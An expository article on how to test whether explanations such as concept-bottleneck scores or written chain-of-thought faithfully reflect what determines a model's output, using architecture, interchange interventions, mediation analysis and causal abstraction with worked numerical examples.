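# Testing whether explanations are faithful by intervening on a communication bottleneck

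## Bottlenecks, bypasses and faithful explanations

A communication bottleneck, or channel, is a part of an AI system that information is designed to pass through on its way to the output. It may be a layer of individually named numbers or a passage of written reasoning. Because people can read the channel's content, developers often present it as an explanation of the output. The explanation is faithful if it states what determined the output, and unfaithful if it only sounds right. One way to test this is to change the channel's content and see what happens to the output.

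*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a bird classifier with two parts. The first takes a photograph and predicts 112 named attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The second, which is much simpler, predicts one of 200 species from the attribute scores. Suppose the photograph shows a gull, the score for "grey wing" is high, and the classifier outputs "gull". A user who looks at the scores may conclude that it did so because of the grey wing. What would make that conclusion true?

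A birdwatcher could agree with an explanation that is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because sensible-looking ones go with right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. The same paper warns that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody has checked it, and this applies to a layer with labelled units too. Researchers have no agreed way to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since the available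 tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

The "because" in the user's conclusion is about the classifier, not about birds. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with knee x-rays. Swelling does not cause arthritis, but a model that grades arthritis may still rely on a predicted swelling score, and editing that score will then change the grade. So "gull because of the grey wing" means roughly that if the grey-wing score had been low and the other scores had stayed the same, the classifier would not have output "gull", or would have been less inclined to. The user also assumes that the output came from the scores and that the grey-wing score represents a grey wing, and either assumption can be false.

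### Around the channel and through it

Some notation helps to keep these apart. Let $x$ be the input and $m = e(x)$ the message, meaning the content of the channel on that input (here, the 112 scores). Let $r(x)$ be everything outside the channel that could carry information from the input to the output. The output is then

$$y = f(m, r).$$

A bypass exists if $f$ depends on $r$, meaning that for some message $m$ there are two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ such that $f(m, r(x_1))$ differs from $f(m, r(x_2))$. For the bird classifier, this would mean two photographs with identical attribute scores and different species predictions. In the design of Koh and colleagues, the species predictor receives only the scores, so $f$ does not depend on $r$. Other designers add a bypass deliberately. Their list of attributes is too short to identify the species, so they also give the predictor some unnamed features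 of the image.

Leakage is a different failure, in which the information goes through the channel but the message carries more than its reading (what a person, or a fixed decoding rule, takes it to mean), and the system uses the surplus. Suppose a user reads any score above 0.5 as "grey wing present", so photographs with scores of 0.91 and 0.97 get the same reading. If the species predictor has learned that 0.97 goes with gulls and 0.91 with terns, it is using information not included in the reading.

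Leakage can also occur when concept scores are rounded to yes or no. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), a study of bird classifiers of this kind, describes a "curved beak" score that responds to cues about the species elsewhere in the image. The species predictor then learns to treat the score as evidence about the species. When a user inspects the beak and corrects the score, the predictor interprets the correction as information about the species rather than the beak.

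The main reason to distinguish leakage from a bypass is that they need different repairs. Closing every route around the channel does not fix leakage. Nor will studying the message, however carefully, reveal a bypass. The literature does not always separate the two. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) writes a bypass as $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, the same form as above in different notation, and counts it as one kind of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that some leakage is benign, and even necessary for an accurate model when the list of concepts is incomplete. This may well be right about accuracy, but it does not make the reading a full account of the output. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage occurs as soon as the representation encodes information outside the concept set. Under the definition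 used here, the system must also use that information, since surplus information that it ignores does not make an explanation false.

Whether extra information counts as a bypass or as leakage sometimes depends on how one defines the channel. Concept embedding models, a family of classifiers, compute a vector for each attribute, show the user a single score derived from it, and predict the species from the vectors. The vectors are a bypass if the channel is the set of displayed scores, but if the channel is the set of vectors and each score is a reading of one, the information the scores omit is leakage. Anyone who reports a test therefore has to state first what counts as the message.

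### Observation and intervention

Collecting many photographs, scores and outputs and checking that they fit together is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a network has a shared trunk and two separate ends, one of which predicts the attributes and the other the species. If both ends are accurate, then on every photograph of a gull the first gives the attributes of a gull and the second gives "gull", and a user who compares them will never see a disagreement. But the species end does not use the attribute scores, so $f$ depends on $r$ alone. Koh and colleagues write this arrangement as $c \leftarrow x \rightarrow y$, where $c$ stands for the concepts, and point out that editing the predicted concepts does not change the prediction of $y$.

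They also describe a model whose species predictor receives both the photograph and the predicted attributes. Editing a score now affects the output, but the photograph also influences it directly, through what they call a side channel. A user who edits "grey wing" to "absent" has changed only one of two sources of information about the wing.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a case small enough to check by hand. A network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and computes three internal values:

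- $i + j$
- $i + j + k$
- $k$

The output is a copy of the middle value, and the weights on the other two are zero. A probe (a simple model trained to recover information from a network's internal values) will find $i + j$ in the first position with perfect accuracy, but changing that position's value, even to a million, would not affect the output.

Finding out what a value affects requires setting it and seeing what follows, because observation shows only which values occur together. This is also true when the channel is written text. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, note that nobody can tell from transcripts alone whether a language model used its written reasoning to reach its answer. To find out, one has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

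### Swaps and high-level models

To intervene on a network, a researcher must choose a value to put in. They could set the grey-wing score to exactly zero, but the network may never produce an exact zero, in which case its response may be poor evidence of how it ordinarily works. Researchers therefore usually take the value from another run.

An interchange intervention, or swap, replaces the message from a base input $b$ with the message from a source input $s$. The researcher runs the network on $s$ and records the message $e(s)$, then runs it on $b$ with $e(s)$ in place of $e(b)$. The output is $f(e(s), r(b))$. Suppose the base is a photograph of a gull and the source is a photograph of a crow. If there is no bypass, the output after the swap must equal the ordinary output for the crow photograph. If the output is still "gull", something other than the message is determining it. The researcher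 can also swap only the grey-wing score and leave the other 111 scores unchanged. The network does produce the borrowed values on real inputs, but there may be no photograph that would produce a crow's message together with a gull's $r(b)$.

To judge whether the output after a swap is correct, the researcher needs a prediction of what it should be. This comes from a high-level model, which is a small causal model with named variables, proposed as a description of what the network computes. For the bird classifier, it could be a chain from photograph to attributes to species. Geiger and colleagues (2021) give an arithmetic example in which a network adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum at some location, and then adds the third. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), the intermediate sum is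 9. If the hypothesis is right, putting the source's intermediate value into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12.

In the small network with the idle first position, this swap changes the value there from 3 to 9, but the output remains 6. The hypothesis about that position therefore fails, although it would have passed the probe test.

A single match proves little, so the high-level model has to predict the outcome for every pair of inputs and for each of its intermediate variables. If interventions on the network and the matching interventions on the high-level model always agree, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops this relation into a general theory.

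### Direct and indirect effects

Swapping the message changes $m$ while keeping $r$ fixed, but one can also change $r$ while keeping $m$ fixed. Both operations belong to mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, first published in 2001) uses the example of discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect their qualifications, which affect hiring. A court wants to know whether sex also influences hiring in other ways, so it asks whether the employer would have made the same decision if the applicant had been of the other sex but had the same qualifications. In the terms used here, the qualifications are the message and discrimination is a bypass.

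Let the output be a number, for example the classifier's score for "gull", and consider the change from base $b$ to source $s$. Pearl's definitions, in the notation above, are:

- total effect: $f(e(s), r(s)) - f(e(b), r(b))$
- indirect effect, through the channel: $f(e(s), r(b)) - f(e(b), r(b))$
- direct effect, around the channel: $f(e(b), r(s)) - f(e(b), r(b))$

Pearl calls these effects "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would naturally have had under one of the two conditions. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted the definition of the direct effect that Robins and Greenland had given in 1992.

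In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in general they do not. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin if and only if treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If the patient gets the drug while aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, nothing happens, so the natural direct effect is zero. If the patient gets the aspirin without the drug, nothing happens either (supposing that aspirin does nothing by itself), so the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the total effect is a recovery, because a treated patient takes both.

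For this reason a direct effect of zero on one pair of inputs does not show that there is no bypass. Pearl has another quantity that comes closer, the controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter fixes the mediator at a chosen value instead of its natural one:

$$f(m, r(s)) - f(m, r(b)).$$

With aspirin fixed at a normal dose, the drug accounts for the entire difference. A bypass, as defined above, exists exactly when this quantity is nonzero for some message and some pair of inputs.

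The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues defines the direct and indirect effects as swaps but compares each result with the output on the new input, where Pearl compares it with the output on the old one. For the aspirin patient, their formulas make each effect equal to the full recovery, while Pearl's make both zero. If there is no bypass, both definitions give a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect equal to the total, so the channel completely mediates the effect of the input.

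Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because doing so would require observing the same person both treated and untreated. With a neural network, a researcher can make this comparison by running the network again from the same starting point with one value changed. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used this method to study gender bias in language models, with single neurons and attention heads (components that move information between words) as the mediators.

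### Kinds of channel and views of the evidence

Researchers apply these ideas to three kinds of channel. Concept layers, like the one in the bird classifier, hold a score or a vector for each named concept. Reasoning steps are the intermediate results that a language model produces before its answer, either as written text (a chain of thought) or as latent vectors that people need a decoder to read. Explainers are separate models that compress another model's activations (its internal numerical values) into a short description. A further model then uses that description to try to reconstruct the activations or predict the original model's behaviour.

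There are four main views on what it takes to establish that such a channel explains the output:

1. Cut the other paths, so that the output has nothing to depend on except the message.
2. Swap the message, and see whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts.
3. Test the rest of the network, by changing what lies outside the channel while the message stays fixed and requiring the output to stay the same.
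4. Check what the message carries, because a system that depends on the message alone may still be using information that no reader would find in it.

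## Removing every other path by design

Suppose a designer builds a system in which nothing except the channel feeds the output. Then $f$ has no second argument, and

$$y = f(m).$$

Any two inputs with the same message must now produce the same output, even if nobody has tried them. Establishing this requires no experiment, only reading the program and checking what data each operation uses.

A swap test cannot guarantee that no bypass exists, because it covers only the pairs of inputs that somebody ran. A bird classifier could pass a million swaps and still have a bypass that matters only for photographs taken at dusk. It is hard to dispute that only architecture can settle whether a bypass exists. The harder questions are how to build a system without a bypass, what trade-offs that requires, and how much the guarantee is worth.

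### Concept layers

Koh and colleagues have a simple recipe. Take an ordinary image network, resize one of its layers so that it has one unit per concept, and train those units to match the concept labels. They tried three ways of training the result:

- Independent: the species predictor learns from the true attributes.
- Sequential: it learns from the scores that the finished attribute predictor produces.
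- Joint: both parts learn together, and a weight sets how much attribute errors count against species errors.

The three networks behave differently, but they all have the same graph, so none of them has a bypass.

In these models the species predictor receives graded scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, study a hard version, whose label predictor accepts only zeros and ones. The concept predictor gives each concept a probability, the program draws a yes or a no for each, and the label predictor works from the drawn values $c$. The final prediction averages over the draws:

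$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid x)}\left[\,p(y \mid c)\,\right].$$

Hardening the concepts limits what the message can carry. It doesn't remove a path, because the soft version already had no other path. For any single draw, the prediction depends only on a list of yes-or-no values. The average over draws (200 in the experiments) also depends on the probabilities.

The channel can also be prose. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a frozen text classifier labels an image from a caption alone. One experiment takes images from the 20 classes that the classifier most often gets wrong, adds to each caption a single concept belonging to the true class, and runs the classifier again. Accuracy rises by 12.2 to 13.8 points, depending on the dataset. This shows that the classifier responds to a concept in the direction a reader would expect, which the architecture does not guarantee,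 even though it ensures that the caption determines the label.

### Three routes from prompt to answer

A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering looks like the same arrangement, with text in the middle. It isn't. Nearly all such models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position the network computes a stack of hidden states, one per layer, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the hidden states at earlier positions. Information in the prompt can therefore reach the answer in three ways:

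- Through the words. The prompt affects which reasoning tokens the model writes, and these affect the answer.
- By direct attention. The answer positions draw on the hidden states at the prompt positions.
- Through the hidden states at the reasoning positions. The model computed these while attending to the prompt, so they can hold information about it that the words do not express.

A person who reads the reasoning has access only to the words.

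Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, block the direct route from prompt to answer. While the model generates its answer, they set the attention score from every answer position to every prompt position to minus infinity in every layer, so the prompt positions get zero weight. The hidden states at the reasoning positions are unchanged and can still carry information from the prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and count any such information as having passed through the reasoning. That is a legitimate choice of channel, but if the channel is supposed to be the text that people read, the hidden states bypass it.

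They also considered deleting the prompt and having the model answer from the reasoning text alone, but they report that masking gives better accuracy and better scores on their faithfulness measures. Masking may be more accurate because the old hidden states carry something useful that the text lacks, though a model might also do worse without a prompt because it has had little training in answering that way.

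*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) gives more direct evidence about what these states contain. It runs two models on school arithmetic problems twice, once with written reasoning and once with a request for only the answer, then copies the hidden state of a single reasoning token into the last position of the answer-only run. For more than 99% of problems, at least one such copy led to the correct answer. This included most of the problems where the written reasoning had ended in a wrong answer. Without copying, the answer-only runs were right 8.7% of the time for one model and 19.8% for the other.

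The 99% should be discounted heavily, because each problem got one attempt for every reasoning token at about half of the layers, and a single success was enough. Some successful copies also led the model to write out its reasoning again with the question still in its context, so the copied state may have acted more like an instruction to reason than like a solution. When the experimenters replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7% of the copies still worked, so it does matter which state is copied. The hidden states probably do hold usable information that the text lacks, but the experiment does not show whether the model normally uses it.

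A model can also use several routes to the answer at once. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines a model that reasons in hidden states instead of words before answering. One intermediate value in a chain of calculations reached the answer through the reasoning positions. When the experimenters blocked the answer position from attending to those positions and the markers around them, accuracy on problems the model had previously solved fell to 3.8%. A later value seems to have reached the answer position directly, so inspecting only the reasoning positions would reveal only part of the computation.

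### Answering from the text alone

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) makes the reasoning text the only path from question to answer by having the model start again from that text. A language model reads a question $q$ and writes a reasoning text $m$ of limited length. The program then removes the question, and the model predicts the answer $a$ from $m$. Because the model computes every hidden state afresh from $m$, it can't use the question directly or the hidden states from reading it. The same network writes $m$ and predicts $a$, but this does not create another path, since its weights are the same for every question.

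An untrained model does badly under this restriction, so Viteri and colleagues train it with the reward

$$R = \ln \pi(a \mid m) - \ln \pi'(a \mid m'),$$

where $\pi(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer after reading its own text, and $\pi'$ and $m'$ are the corresponding probability and text from a frozen copy of the original model. The model thus earns a reward for writing text that makes the correct answer more probable than the original model's text did. A further term penalises text that the original model would have been unlikely to write, which discourages private codes.

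For comparison, they trained a second model in the same way, except that its answer step also receives the question. They then damaged both models' reasoning, for instance by deleting tokens or replacing characters. On ARC, a set of science questions, the text-only model lost 25 points more accuracy than the other, as expected, since it had only the reasoning to answer from. On long additions, it lost 1.5 points less than the other. A damage test on additions therefore could not have shown which model had a second route to the answer, though reading the program would have quickly shown it.

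### Handing the last step to a program

Researchers can also have a program, rather than the network, perform the final step. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into a decision. In one task, a language model marks a student's chemistry answer against a checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true. When the model writes the grade itself, it often fails to update the grade after someone edits the checklist. In the tool version, the model fills in the checklist and then writes a call to a program, passing it a list of true and false values. The program counts the true values and returns the total as the grade.

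To compare the two versions, Somov and colleagues compute $F_{\text{ID}}$, the share of cases in which the decision agrees with the model's own checklist, and $F_{\text{Strong}}$, the share in which the decision also agrees with the edited checklist after an edit. The difference, $\Delta = F_{\text{ID}} - F_{\text{Strong}}$, is the share of cases that look faithful before the edit but not after it.

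With the tool, most gaps across eight models and four tasks fall below 0.03, and none exceeds 0.03 on the fact-checking task, AVeriTeC. Without the tool, Qwen-3 8B's gap on AVeriTeC is 0.63 in the paper's discussion of tools but 0.41 in its main table. On chemistry grading with the tool, the gaps for models with seven or eight billion parameters drop to 0.02 or less, while those for two smaller models, Gemma-2 2B and Falcon-3 3B, remain at 0.26 and 0.18.

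A gap remains even though the program is exact, because the guarantee covers only the argument of the call, not the checklist. The model writes the argument with the question and the student's answer still in its context, and nothing forces it to copy the edited checklist. Somov and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to small models' difficulty in writing correct calls, which may be right. Either way, a user can be certain of changing what the program works from only by editing the argument itself.

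It is also unclear why the gap shrinks, because the tool changes two things at once. It does the counting for the model, and it stops the question from influencing the decision in the last step. Somov and colleagues mostly credit the counting, but they favour the second explanation for CRUXEval, where the task is to predict what a piece of code returns. There, the larger Qwen models followed edits to the written execution trace worst without the tool, presumably because they could work out the result from the code, and they improved most with it. A small gap is also not much of an achievement in itself. The gap cannot exceed $F_{\text{ID}}$, so a model that rarely writes a usable call will have a small gap too.

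### The cost, and bypasses added on purpose

The tool did nothing for accuracy on chemistry grading and lowered it on the other three tasks. These are averages over the twelve models that Somov and colleagues tested:

| Task | What the model writes first | Accuracy when the model decides | Accuracy when the program decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | Checklist | 0.28 | 0.29 |
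| Checking statements against a table (TabFact) | Query | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Fact-checking claims (AVeriTeC) | Answers to sub-questions | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Predicting the output of code (CRUXEval) | Execution trace | 0.40 | 0.30 |

On TabFact, a model that writes a faulty query can still guess correctly by looking at the table, but the program can only execute the query.

The accuracy lost by answering from text alone varies in the same way. Over five sets of questions, the text-only model of Viteri and colleagues averages 66.6%, against 70.2% for the model that also receives the question. The text-only model is about a percentage point better on ARC and addition problems, but on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, it scores 55.5% against the other model's 68.7%. One plausible reason is that a question about law or medicine contains many details that matter, and 150 tokens of reasoning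 may not preserve them all.

For concept layers, the figures in Koh and colleagues help locate the source of the lost accuracy more exactly. On knee x-rays, the bottleneck does not increase error. On birds, the standard network misclassifies 17.5% of photographs, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9%, and the other two bottlenecks about 24%. The standard network also passes everything through a layer of 112 units, but those units were not trained to stand for attributes. When Koh and colleagues removed this layer, the error hardly changed (17.3%). Forcing all the information through 112 units therefore added almost no error, and the increase came from requiring those units to represent attributes.

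Havasi and colleagues identify two sources of this loss in hard models. One is that the concept predictor treats concepts as independent given the input, so it cannot represent the fact that an animal with fur will not have scales. Letting each concept prediction depend on the earlier ones raised bird classification accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%, within about a percentage point of the best soft model.

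The other source is an incomplete list of concepts. The design assumes that once the concepts are known, the input has nothing further to say about the label, or in terms of mutual information, $I(y; x \mid c) = 0$. If two species differ only in an attribute that is not on the list, the assumption fails and no amount of training will help. Havasi and colleagues measure how nearly it holds with a completeness score,

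$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

the share of the available information about the label that the concepts supply by themselves. It is 1 when the concepts suffice.

People can rarely list every relevant concept, so designers began to restore the path that the bottleneck had removed. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the network learns, up to 100 for the bird task. With this channel, hard models trained on an incomplete list match the accuracy of soft ones. When users switch the channel off, the program fills in the unnamed concepts with values typical of the named ones, so the prediction again depends only on the named concepts. Accuracy then drops to that of a model without the side channel.

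Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that many later designs fit the same scheme, a predictor $p(y \mid c, z)$ in which $z$ is the bypass. In a concept residual model, $z$ is a vector computed from the input, and a neural network receives it together with the concept scores. A concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence, and mixes them according to the score $c_i$:

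$$z_i = c_i\, z_{i,1} + (1 - c_i)\, z_{i,2}.$$

The score $c_i$ controls how the two vectors are mixed, but both vectors come from the input and can carry any information about it. Setting $c_i$ to 1 leaves $z_{i,1}$, which still differs between photographs.

A bypass can make up for a predictor that is too simple, as well as for missing concepts. For example, a linear predictor, which only adds up weighted scores, cannot compute the label "exactly one of A and B is present" from attributes A and B. With a bypass, the network can pass along "A without B" and "B without A" as ready-made features, and a weighted sum is then enough. Debot and Marra also found that models trained only for accuracy rely on the bypass even where the concepts are sufficient and the predictor is flexible enough to use them. They measured this with a Sidechannel Independence Score, which compares predictions made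 with and without the bypass. A designer who adds a bypass to cover a few missing attributes therefore cannot be sure that the network will use it only for those.

Researchers disagree about how much harm side channels do. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) states, citing Havasi and colleagues, that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene. But Havasi and colleagues found that correcting concepts improved the side-channel models about as much as it improved a model trained on the full list of concepts, except on birds when training had used only one or two groups of concepts. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still get a lot of its information from the side channel, so these experiments don't establish what else the output depends on.

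### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee that equal messages give equal outputs, whatever the inputs, applies to the message exactly as the next component receives it. If messages contain scores, they are equal only when the scores match to the last decimal place. The guarantee also has to hold for the program that actually runs. Language-model software normally stores hidden states for reuse, and a text-only design that failed to discard them would again let information about the input reach the next component without passing through the text.

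The bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the output depends on every part of the message, so a score shown in the message may have no effect on the output. It also doesn't guarantee anything about how the message was produced. Viteri and colleagues note that their model could in principle work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that leads to it. They think this is unlikely, given the message's limited length and the penalty on unusual text, but they claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer.

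The guarantee does not cover what the message means. Koh and colleagues' standard network has the same guarantee as their bottleneck models, although nobody has labelled its 112 units. Labelling the units helps only partly. As *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out, training requires each concept to be predictable from its unit but does not prevent the unit from encoding other things, in the worst case the entire input. Hard concepts leave less room for this but do not eliminate it, since eight yes-or-no values are enough to number 200 species and the bird classifier has 112. In practice, hard concepts do seem to help. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test in which the experimenters shuffled the concept labels, so that a model whose predictions depended on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. A hard model stayed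 at or near chance, while a label-free model, which takes its concepts from a vision-language model instead of human annotators, remained almost as accurate as before.

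## The causal abstraction criterion applied to a trained channel

A bottleneck design determines which paths exist, but not how the channel's content affects the output. Most systems with readable messages also have other paths to the output. Experiments can examine both the content's effect and the role of these other paths. Researchers who rely on swaps consider an explanation faithful if it correctly predicts how the system will respond to an intervention.

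The argument for this standard starts from what explanations are for. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt an interventionist account, in which explaining why something happened means finding what made the difference, answering questions about what would have happened otherwise, and making it possible, at least in principle, to control the outcome. A user who wonders whether the bird classifier would still have output "gull" with a lower grey-wing score is asking what would have happened otherwise.

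Weaker standards accept bad explanations. The popular explanation method LIME fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs near the one of interest. Geiger and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that LIME gives the same explanation for two networks that behave identically but work differently inside, so it cannot show how either network reached its output. A network's full list of weights can be used to predict the effect of every intervention, but nobody can follow it. A good high-level model is short enough to understand and still correctly predicts what happens inside the network.

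If an explanation correctly predicts the result of every intervention on the parts it names, then the process it describes responds to those interventions as the real process does. It is hard to see how the explanation could still be wrong at that level of detail.

### Translating between a network and a high-level model

Comparing interventions on a network with interventions on a high-level model requires a translation between the two, which Geiger and colleagues call an alignment. An alignment has two parts. The first is a partition of the network into disjoint sets of parts, called cells, with one cell $\Pi_V$ for each high-level variable $V$ and a leftover cell $\Pi_\bot$ for any parts that correspond to no variable. The second is a map $\pi_V$ for each variable, which turns the values of its cell into values of $V$. Many cell values may map to the same value of $V$.

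A small network in the paper by Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how this works. It takes two pairs of numbers and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal numbers or both contain unequal ones. For the first pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$, it computes two units:

$$\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1).$$

Both units are zero if the numbers in the first pair are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The cell for the variable "first pair equal" therefore consists of these two units, and its map returns "true" when the units have the same value. Two more units encode the second pair in the same way. The next layer has four units that correspond to no variable, so they go into the leftover cell.

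Taken together, the maps give a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the high-level model, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of the network $\mathcal{N}$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),$$

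where $\text{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i)$ is the state that the network reaches under $i$. There are two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a high-level result. One can intervene on the network and translate the state it reaches, or translate the intervention first and run the high-level model. The equation requires the two to agree, and in mathematical terms intervening and abstracting then commute.

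*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the equation alone does not determine where each variable is in the network. The alignment specifies that location. For a channel, the location is most of the claim, because the user is told that the score on the screen, rather than another part of the network, led to the output.

Leftover parts keep working during an intervention and may affect the output, so a bypass would be in the leftover cell. In the example that Geiger and colleagues work through in 2023, the interventions target only inputs and aligned units. (Strict training, a later method, also intervenes on the rest.)

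### One swap in numbers

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two truth values, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false, and should output "true" only if both are true. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1. It gets all four inputs right:

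| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| false, false | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | false |

The hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores the first truth value, $h_2$ stores the second, and the network then combines them. We take (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, and swap $h_1$. In the high-level model, the first variable becomes true and the second stays true, so the output should be "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.45 and $h_2$ stays at 0.50. The sum is 0.95 and the output is "false".

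The hypothesis fails because each unit also contains a little of the other input. When both inputs are true, these two contributions of 0.05 lift the sum above 1, and a swap from a source with a different second value removes one of them. Nobody could have found this from the network's answers, because they are all correct.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Few trained networks satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers usually report the share of swaps that do. For a variable $V$ and $n$ possible inputs, interchange intervention accuracy is

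$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\left[\, \mathcal{H}_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = \kappa\!\left(\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_V \leftarrow s}(b)\right) \right].$$

$\mathcal{H}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's output on $b$ with $V$ set to its value on $s$, and $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ with $\Pi_V$ set to its value on $s$. The function $\kappa$ converts the network's output into a high-level one, for example by picking the label with the highest score. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 1 over all pairs means the high-level model, with $V$ as its only intermediate variable, is an abstraction of the network.

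The truth-value network has 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, which makes 32 swaps. Six of them fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. Eight of the 32 use the same input as base and source, so they change nothing. Among the other 24, the high-level model predicts "true" six times, and the network outputs "false" in all six. In these 24 swaps, the hypothesis is therefore right only when it predicts "false", which is also what the network outputs on most inputs. An IIA means little without knowing which pairs went into it and how often the swap should have changed the output. Geiger and colleagues build this dependence into their general definition of approximate abstraction, in which the researcher chooses a distribution over interventions, a way of comparing results and a way of averaging.

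The high-level model also affects IIA only through its output. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that once that output is known, the model's variables, mechanisms and graph do not affect the score. Two descriptions of a bird classifier's unit, such as "grey wing" and "wing of a colour common in seabirds", would get the same IIA if they led to the same predictions on every tested pair.

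### Training a variable into a chosen place

If a network does not store a variable where a designer wants it, the designer can train it to. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call their method interchange intervention training. The designer picks a variable $V$ and a set of units $\Pi_V$. The program then swaps the values of those units between many pairs of inputs, and adjusts the weights so that the output moves towards the high-level model's output under the same swap. The loss is

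$$L(\theta) = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\!\left( \mathcal{H}_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; \mathcal{N}^{\theta}_{\Pi_V \leftarrow s}(b) \right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The correction flows back through both runs, so weights that come before the swapped units get two updates, one from the base run and one from the source run.

If the loss is zero over all pairs, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network. The reverse does not hold, since a network can give the right output after every swap and still have a loss above zero. In the truth-value network, a single update was enough to make all 32 swaps match. The swap worked out above now gives a sum about 0.13 over the threshold, and the four ordinary answers are still right.

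A larger experiment shows what this adds to more familiar training. Each input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer that selects one of the other three, and the network must name the selected digit. The high-level model has a variable for the digit in each position, and the designers assigned each variable to the matching quarter of an early layer. In the test images, digits appear in positions where they never appeared during training. All figures are percentages:

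| Training | Test accuracy | IIA on training images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Ordinary, plus predicting each digit from its quarter | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Ordinary, plus images with quarters pasted from other images | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| Interchange, same position only | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Interchange, also between positions | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |

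The second row is closest to how designers usually label a channel. Small classifiers learned to read each digit from its quarter of the layer, and the network learned to make the digits easy to read, but the IIA barely changed. Training a location to contain a variable therefore doesn't ensure that the network uses the variable from there. A concept bottleneck has the advantage that the rest of the network can use only the values in the bottleneck, although it may still use them in an unexpected way.

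Pasting quarters between images worked nearly as well as swapping internal values, probably because the early layers of this kind of network keep information from each part of an image in the corresponding position. On a language task that required relating two sentences, adding examples gave perfect accuracy but a very low IIA, while interchange training brought both to nearly 100%.

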